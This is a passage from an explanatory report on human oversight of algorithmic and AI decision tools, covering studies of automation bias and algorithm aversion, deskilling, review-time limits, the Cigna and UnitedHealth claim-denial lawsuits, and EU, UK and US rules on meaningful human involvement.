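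Cadets also changed their answers less often in general. The paper's summary tables put the switching rate at 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets, but its comparison of the experimental conditions gives 11.6% and 6.5%, with no explanation for the discrepancy. The cadets switched roughly 40% less often on either measure.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and familiarity with AI may explain why the cadets resisted wrong advice, but say they cannot prove it. Chatbots came into wide use between the two surveys, so the public might have responded differently in 2025. The researchers respond that recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. The cadets were also better at the task. In practice they got 77% correct, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. But in the adjusted analysis, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted who would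 follow wrong advice.

The researchers also consider the cadets better calibrated because the cadets took into account how well tested the adviser was said to be. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both conditions. But both kinds of adviser gave correct and incorrect advice at random, so the description was unrelated to accuracy, and responding to such descriptions helps only if they are true.

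The results on algorithm aversion are much less clear. Kahn and colleagues report that participants in both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that aversion was far more common than automation bias. But the totals behind this figure closely match the number of easier rounds with AI advice of any kind, including advice that agreed with the participant's first answer. About half of that advice was correct, so a figure of 45% would mean that participants rejected some 90% of the correct advice.

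The most likely explanation is that the count includes people who answered correctly, received advice that agreed, and kept their answer. If so, the number of true rejections is smaller than the count, because these people rejected nothing, but the published totals do not show by how much. The experiment is good evidence that these cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but weak evidence about how often either group rejected correct advice.

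The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because participants who received no advice had no chance to change their answers. The cadets were students answering a survey for a small course bonus, so the results may not apply to officers in combat.

### Doctors who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested whether experience protects professionals from accepting wrong recommendations. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

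| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions. But the comparison between correct and wrong suggestions combines the help from correct ones with the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates how much wrong suggestions reduce accuracy compared with no suggestion. The researchers also simulated the software and chose how often it was wrong.

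In a smaller experiment, experience gave more protection. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers examine 20 brain scans with and without AI. An aneurysm is a bulge in a blood vessel, and on some scans the software marked a harmless structure as one. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI, but only 23.3% when they saw its false marks. Very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

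Operators may change an answer after seeing a recommendation for different reasons. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, some radiology residents changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and others because they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. In those cases, the advice may have made them surer of a judgement without making them look at the image again.

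Resisting wrong advice and accepting correct advice are separate skills. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) measured both in a dermatology task for professionals and an art task for non-experts. Misleading advice reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 43.9% in dermatology and from 51.2% to 34.0% in art. In dermatology, participants whose first answer was right kept it 85% of the time when the advice was wrong, but participants whose first answer was wrong switched only 10% of the time when the advice was right. In the art task, participants who did best against misleading advice tended to do worse when the advice was correct, so a test that used only wrong advice would have overrated them.

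In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues report a similar mixture of gains and losses from an experiment with 180 radiologists. Access to the patient's clinical history improved diagnoses, but AI predictions did not do so on average. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was confident and worsened them when it was uncertain, so a hospital that looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the tool made no difference. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and ignored how much these overlapped with what the radiologists already knew.

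#### Language models in diagnosis

Language models raise the same problem, but a doctor who consults one receives a written argument instead of a mark or a score. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to check its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. One group received the original recommendations, and the other received versions with deliberate errors in three cases.

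In a trial of AI-trained doctors working from written cases, those given the original AI recommendations scored 84.9% on average and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Training in AI did not prevent automation bias, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training reduced the bias. The doctors also could not examine a patient or order a test to resolve a doubt.

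Two other trials compared doctors with and without a language model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors gained almost nothing from using it, either because they rejected its conclusions or because they did not know how to prompt it.

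The same research group found a benefit in 2025, in *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*. In this trial, 92 doctors described how they would manage a patient, for instance whether they would order another test or start a treatment. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone. Management questions often have several acceptable answers, and a doctor can use a model's list of considerations without having to accept or reject a single diagnosis.

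### Judges who override risk scores

American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial often see an algorithm's risk score or recommendation and can override it. It is hard to tell whether an override was right, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a new offence outside. These missing outcomes create the same partial verification problem as a scan that nobody opens.

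Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed a way around this in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. Their method relies on courts assigning cases to judges more or less at random, and on some judges releasing far more defendants than others. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges chose which cases to override no better than if they had picked at random, like operator B in the example above.

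The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm in accuracy and fairness. The evidence suggests that they made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and that less successful judges overreacted to striking details of a case. A rule against overrides would have improved most judges' decisions but worsened those of the best judges. The court could not have identified the best judges from the average override rate.

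*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The court gave the judge a risk assessment, based on the defendant's age and criminal history, in a random selection of cases. The assessment made little difference to the judge's decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. A later analysis by Imai, Ben-Michael and other colleagues, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), found that the assessment did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and that following the algorithm automatically would have made them worse.

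The two sets of results compare different things, though they appear to conflict. Angelova and colleagues examined how well judges chose when to override an algorithm already in use. The Wisconsin researchers examined whether decisions improved as a whole, and they studied a different court and tool and used a different measure of error. Together, the results do not support trusting either judges or algorithms in general. Overrides helped where judges had information that the tool lacked, as the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County did.

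### Rejecting correct information

According to a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, cited in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people under-rely on AI more often than they over-rely on it, although the context matters a great deal. Discussions of oversight tend to focus on over-reliance.

Some operators override a system's recommendations because they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to choose between an algorithm's forecasts and a person's, often their own. People who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistakes. This is a poor way to judge a forecaster, but losing confidence can be reasonable when an error suggests a wider fault, as when the Allegheny tool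 wrongly received zeros from its database.

The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 shows how much harm rejecting correct information can do. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas and flew towards the ship. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own wrong judgement.

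The Navy's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and that they had seen a military code. The investigation attributed these reports to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected.

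Aegis supplied correct data, but people misread or misreported it before it reached the captain, so the crew did not weigh a recommendation from the machine and decide against it. The display also contributed. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and recommended looking into whether the large screens could show that an aircraft was ascending or descending.

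Signal detection theory helps explain why the crew needed so little evidence to treat the aircraft as hostile. They had intelligence warnings of a possible attack and were already in combat, so they thought a hostile aircraft likely. They also knew the danger of waiting, since 37 sailors had died the year before when Iraqi missiles hit the USS *Stark*, whose crew had not defended the ship. Both considerations lowered the amount of evidence they required. More deference to Aegis might have saved the airliner, but only if someone had noticed that the Aegis data contradicted what the captain was hearing.

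### Losing the skill to disagree

To override wrong advice, an operator must be able to do at least part of the task alone. Routine use of AI might weaken that ability. A 2025 study examined whether this happens in colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. During the examination, AI software can mark polyps on the screen, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer if not removed.

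Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

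The researchers think that doctors who got used to the software became less attentive when they had to work without it. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those done with AI. Tired or hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas even if they have lost no skill. Critics also doubted that experienced doctors could lose so much skill within three months.

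The results with AI are another reason for caution. After the software arrived, doctors who used it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the 28.4% found before it arrived. Loss of skill could explain this drop only if the software failed to make up for the loss, but randomised trials elsewhere have generally found that such software increases detection. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could lower detection both with and without the software. Doctors were also not randomly assigned to use the software, so the patients examined with it may have differed from those examined without it.

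To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some doctors to work with the software for months and others to work without it, then test both groups without it on comparable patients. The Polish result is a good reason to run such a trial, because an operator whose skill has declined will also be worse at recognising when the software has missed something.

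## Time, authority and legal duties in civilian use

An operator with the skill to catch an error still needs time to look for it. The number of cases, the size of the staff and the length of the working day limit how much scrutiny each case can get:

minutes per case = (reviewers × review hours per day × 60) ÷ cases per day

In a hypothetical example, a benefits office receives 480 recommendations a day to continue or stop a payment. Four caseworkers each have six hours a day to review them, which leaves three minutes per case. A proper check takes 12 minutes, because the caseworker has to open the file, compare the recorded income with the payslips and ring the claimant if the two disagree.

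Suppose the system is wrong in 5% of cases, or 24 a day. Suppose also that a three-minute look catches 20% of the errors in the cases it covers, and a proper check catches 80%.

| What the office does | Caseworkers needed | Errors caught, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes on every case | 4 | About 5 |
| Proper check of 120 random cases, none of the rest | 4 | About 5 |
| Proper check of 120 cases that contain half the errors | 4 | About 10 |
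| Proper check of every case | 16 | About 19 |

The third option is the best use of four caseworkers, but the office needs some way to tell which cases are doubtful. The system's own confidence scores are little help in finding errors that received high scores.

The fourth option is expensive. If a caseworker needs 20 minutes to decide a case by hand, the office would need about 27 caseworkers without the software. The software saves 23 of those posts with three-minute checks but only 11 with proper ones. An organisation that bought the system to save money therefore has a strong reason to keep the checks short.

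How long a check should take depends on the judgement involved. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives the example of a photograph of a driver. Confirming that the picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether that person is committing an offence.

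### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

The American health insurer Cigna reviews some claims with a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"). Customers who sued the company in California in July 2023 allege that the software flags treatments that do not match preset criteria, and that Cigna's doctors then deny the claims in batches without opening the patients' files. They allege that the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to Hilton (2025), in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, the news organisation ProPublica had earlier reported these figures, citing company documents.

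If the figures are right, the doctors spent a total of about 100 hours on the 300,000 denials, or two and a half weeks' work for one person. Spending five minutes on each file would have taken 25,000 hours, which is full-time work for more than 70 doctors over the same two months.

Cigna disputes this picture. In a statement quoted by Hilton, it said that PxDx speeds up payment for common, relatively inexpensive tests and treatments, that the review happens only after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra even if Cigna denies the claim. It also said that the process does not use AI or an algorithm, and Cigna (2025) repeated in its formal answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is not an "algorithm". But a simple matching rule raises the same oversight problem, because if a patient's record justifies a test for a reason that the billing codes do not show, someone has to open the record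 to find out.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California granted part of Cigna's request to dismiss the case and denied the rest. A court at this stage generally accepts the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true, so the ruling does not establish that the doctors spent 1.2 seconds per claim.

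Under Cigna's insurance plans, a medical director would determine whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it complied because doctors used PxDx to make the denials. In the ruling, Drozd held that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He added that, at the alleged speed, the doctors could not even oversee the algorithm.

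Drozd found that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that these three had no such letter, and the plaintiffs offered nothing to contradict this. Their mistake shows how hard it is for patients to tell whether software played a part in a refusal.

Drozd dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let three of them continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to administer their plans faithfully. One of the three left the case in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). In a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the remaining two proposed to ask the court by 29 October 2026 to treat the case as a class action. The trial was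 set for 30 November 2027. Cigna had already handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and faced a similar lawsuit in Connecticut.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The lawsuit against UnitedHealth, another American insurer, concerns nH Predict, a program that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses it for stays in skilled nursing facilities. Patients and the families of deceased patients allege that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors to deny coverage. UnitedHealth says the program does not make coverage decisions, and UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly every allegation.

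The best-known number in the case is also an allegation by the plaintiffs, who say UnitedHealth knows that the model "has a 90% error rate", as Mealey's reported in *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). Their complaint bases the figure on appeals, alleging that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed.

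Even if both numbers are correct, they do not give the error rate. Out of 100,000 denials, 200 patients would appeal and 180 would win. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800 cases, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate across all denials. But many patients who deserved cover may have been too ill to appeal.

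The court has not decided what role nH Predict played. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims but let two based on the insurance contract continue. Both concern whether UnitedHealth kept to its written statement that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins left whether the tool makes coverage decisions to be resolved later in the case.

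Elkins cited an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing fits the plaintiffs' account, but a change of reviewer, policy or staff incentives at the same time could have caused the same rise.

Her order gives the plaintiffs access to evidence that could help distinguish between these explanations. UnitedHealth must produce documents on how the tool works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions, and how the company's internal AI review board oversaw it. The company does not have to reveal the source code or the underlying data, but it must produce records of how it evaluated and paid care coordinators and medical directors. The news outlet STAT reported in 2023 that managers had told naviHealth staff to keep patients'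 stays within 1% of the length the program projected. If the records confirm this, employees with formal authority to disagree with the program would have had almost no room to do so. The Becker's article *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* includes a response from Optum, another UnitedHealth subsidiary, that naviHealth is not generative AI. That response does not settle how much weight staff gave its predictions.

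*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, May 2026) set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for the plaintiffs to seek class-action status and an approximate trial-ready date of 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because at a hearing on 1 September Elkins extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026).

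### When rejecting costs more than accepting

A system can discourage overrides without forbidding them. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which migrants' cases officials should pursue for enforcement, including removal from the country. The Guardian reported in November 2024 that officials had to write an explanation and tick boxes giving their reasons if they rejected a recommendation, but could accept one by clicking a button, without explanation. Its report drew on training manuals and other documents that the campaign group Privacy International had obtained. The Home Office described the tool as rules-based, not AI, and said that a person remained responsible for each decision.

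The extra work limits how often officials can disagree. Suppose an official has an average of three minutes per case, accepting takes two minutes, and rejecting takes 12. The official can then reject at most 10% of recommendations without falling behind:

0.90 × 2 + 0.10 × 12 = 3 minutes

This leaves enough time if the system is wrong in 5% of cases. If a faulty update raises the error rate to 20%, correcting every error would take an average of four minutes per case, which is more time than the official has, so some errors would go uncorrected.

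There is a good argument for requiring officials to give written reasons when they override a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most of the American judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and having to write a reason might have stopped some careless overrides. Written reasons also help an organisation find recurring faults. But wrongly accepting a recommendation can do as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, and if an official can accept with just a click, there is no evidence that they looked at the case.

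Workplace pressure can have the same effect as paperwork. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used a program that sorted jobseekers into three categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the category. According to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that advisers changed fewer than one category in a hundred, but given these pressures, the low rate does not show that the categories were right.

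In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a program compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax data and generated debt notices. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but the EDPS says many processed them without a proper review because management set targets for the number issued. These employees may have been able to recognize a doubtful debt, but the targets discouraged them from checking.

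Operators may also put their employer's interests first without any explicit target. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and tended to put the company's interests above fairness. An overseer with these priorities can let discrimination through even with plenty of time and information.

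### The moral crumple zone

When a decision turns out badly, the person who signed it is the easiest to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. In a moral crumple zone, an operator who had little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

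One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and pilots who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude suddenly had to do so. They made serious mistakes and the aircraft stalled. Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on those mistakes and gave too little weight to how automation had contributed to them. In a passage the EDPS quotes, she says that people are bad at jumping into an emergency at the last minute.

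This can happen even when the operator is partly at fault. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. According to the EDPS, the National Transportation Safety Board found that her distraction had delayed any response and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

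A caseworker with three minutes per case is in a similar position when a recommendation is based on a false record. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the ability to prevent harm. Before blaming the caseworker, the organisation should identify the fact that would have revealed the error and show that the caseworker had time to find it and was free to act on it.

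### The EU's AI Act

The lawsuits against Cigna and UnitedHealth depend heavily on what the insurers promised in their own documents. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires human oversight of every "high-risk" system, a category that includes many medical devices and systems for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration.

Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

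- understand the system's abilities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and report serious problems. If it controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

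These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

Articles 14 and 26 require more than a person at the end of the process, but they set no minimum review time. An overseer with three minutes per case might lack the "necessary support", although a court would have to decide that.

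Neither article expressly requires anyone to check cases the system did not flag. The duty to monitor for anomalies could cover them, since a hospital can hardly notice a filter's misses without checking some of the scans it cleared. But a hospital could also read the duty as covering only crashes and strange outputs. Under the strictest rule in Article 14, when a system remotely identifies someone from a face or other physical trait, two qualified people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The rule does not require anyone to check cases where the system found no match.

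The rules also only partly cover missing facts. One concerns the data the model receives, and another requires the provider's instructions to describe the system's limitations. Even if both are followed, an overseer might still not know that a family's earlier child-welfare reports are no longer counted in today's score.

These duties may not apply to some software that selects facts. Article 6 exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a preparatory task for a person's assessment. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A summary can determine the result of a case by leaving out the decisive fact, but a developer could still argue that a program for summarising case files, such as the one the Home Office tested on asylum interviews, is merely preparatory.

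### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

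Under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign every decision as a token gesture. The overseer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after automated fraud signals. It found that the human involvement Uber described was little more than symbolic.

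The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan and sells the score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about her score. SCHUFA explained its scoring only in general terms and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, decided whether to lend.

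The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had said that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court reasoned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in the protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

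The bank employee in this case had the same problem as the Allegheny screeners, who saw a score but not its inputs. The court treated this kind of dependence as a reason to consider more than who formally makes the decision, but it did not specify how much reliance is "strong". A bank that rejects 98% of applicants with low scores probably meets the test, while one that also considers an interview and payslips might not.

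Article 22 applies most clearly when no person sees the case. If software rejects a job application that no recruiter opens, the decision is solely automated. A hotline tool that gives a child a low score may leave the child in danger, but it is debatable whether taking no action is a "decision" about that child. The rights under Article 22 also belong to the person affected, who may not know that there is anything to contest. For example, a woman whose mammogram the software wrongly cleared has no reason to ask for a human review.

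### The UK's test of meaningful involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK with new rules, which took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. The government can make regulations that specify what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

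The new law also permits more automated decisions than before, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. An organisation that makes a significant decision automatically must tell the person about it and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. These safeguards do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved in the decision, so an organisation can avoid them by claiming more oversight than it provides.

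The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, said in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, written under the earlier law, that reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and should consider all the available input data and additional factors. The requirement to consider additional factors is close to a requirement for independent information. An official who sees only a recommendation and a summary built from the same records would struggle to meet it.

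However, the guidance covers only the recommendations that reviewers receive. It does not help officials find cases that a tool has ranked too low to reach them, and those cases may never produce a recommendation for anyone to be meaningfully involved in.

### The American exemption for clinical software

American law uses human oversight in the opposite way. Where the AI Act requires oversight of risky systems, a 2016 amendment to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device because a clinician can check it. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

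1. It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

The head-CT and mammography tools fail the first condition because they analyse images. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains the fourth in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance reissued in January 2026 to replace a 2022 version. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the input data, the algorithm's logic, and the data and studies behind it. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. Software for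 urgent decisions does not qualify, because the clinician may not have time for an independent review.

The earlier guidance expected software to offer a list of options. In the 2026 version, the FDA said it would not enforce the device rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions. Seeing several options at least prompts a doctor to compare them, so the change makes the independent review more important.

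Of the rules discussed here, the FDA's advice on missing and corrupted inputs deals most directly with facts that the operator cannot see. It could have helped the Allegheny screeners if their software had detected that the zeros were false, but a false zero looks like an ordinary number.

The exemption is based on the assumption that a doctor can catch bad advice, but it does not protect patients when the software gives no advice. A doctor cannot review the basis of an alert that never appeared, and may never learn that it was missing. Exempt software also does not need FDA review of its sensitivity before hospitals start to use it.

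### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules of this kind can do harm. He examined 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, some emphasised the operator's discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement. Green found little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies call for. They follow bad advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor warnings reliably solve the problem.

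He worries mainly about what happens when governments assume otherwise. A promise of human oversight makes it easier to adopt a flawed algorithm, because its defenders can answer any objection to its errors by saying that a person will catch them. When that person misses an error, the agency and the vendor can blame him or her. On this view, the American exemption is particularly risky because it relaxes outside scrutiny of the software on the condition that the clinician can check it.

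Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its elected representatives would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. This would place the burden of proof on the agency before anyone was harmed, rather than on the individual caseworker afterwards.

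Some field evidence is more favourable to human oversight than Green suggests. The Allegheny screeners caught many scores that were too low, and the Moscow radiologists caught every bleed that the tools missed. Both groups had independent information and knew how to do the job without software. This supports Sterz and colleagues' narrower conclusion that oversight can work if demanding conditions are met. It also supports Green's requirement for evidence, since an agency that cannot show its staff meet those conditions has no grounds for relying on their oversight.

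In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object to judging people only by how many errors they correct. A person in the process may also explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity, slow down a harmful procedure or give the applicant someone to argue with. For example, a judge who never improves on a risk score can still listen to a defendant. But they accept that adding a person carelessly can produce "the worst of both worlds", and they want regulators to examine the person and the machine as one system.

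Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and asks how institutions can guard against this. He borrows ideas from democratic government, such as limited terms for overseers, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. Regular renewal of authority would also help with a weakness in Green's proposal, which is that public approval before adoption does not protect against a filter that gets worse two years later.

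Green's approach also has practical drawbacks. A public review takes time, and the existing human process continues to produce its own errors in the meantime. Elected representatives may be no better than caseworkers at judging a technical claim, so the review would depend heavily on the quality of the evidence they are given. The evidence for a filter would have to include a check of cases the system had cleared, which few agencies would volunteer to pay for.

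Regulators have taken up some of this criticism. In one paper, the EDPS lists 12 common assumptions about human oversight that it considers wrong or misleading. These include the assumptions that a decision is not automated if a person is present, that operators have real authority to override, and that people and machines together do better than either alone. The EDPS says the paper does not offer a legal interpretation, so it does not change what the AI Act or the GDPR requires.

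Another of the 12 assumptions is that a system will hand unusual cases over to a person. The EDPS points out that a system may not detect that a case is beyond its competence, and that even one that detects high uncertainty may have no mechanism for passing the case on. It wants a benefits system to alert an official when, for example, income records conflict. Such an alert would help when the system's own records conflict, but not when a relevant fact is missing from all of them.

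The EDPS is also sceptical that explanations improve oversight. It cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described in short texts. When the software's recommendation was wrong and came with a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately. A clear explanation can make bad advice more convincing, which is a problem for any law that treats such an explanation as enough for an independent review.

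The EDPS also does not accept human oversight as a substitute for a sound system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many of them lacked the time, the tools or enough understanding of the system to challenge it confidently.

Where operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS suggests a presumption of automation, meaning that the organisation should set up its safeguards as if the system were deciding by itself. In the benefits office with four caseworkers, this would mean testing the software as if nobody would check the 480 recommendations, because three minutes per recommendation is too little to catch most of the errors.

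## Which changes to displays and procedures improve oversight

An office that cannot properly check every case can still change three things: when caseworkers see the recommendation, what appears beside it, and how managers test the caseworkers' checks. Each change addresses a particular failure, so making caseworkers think harder will not supply facts missing from a file, and adding those facts will not help if caseworkers approve the file without reading it.

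### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

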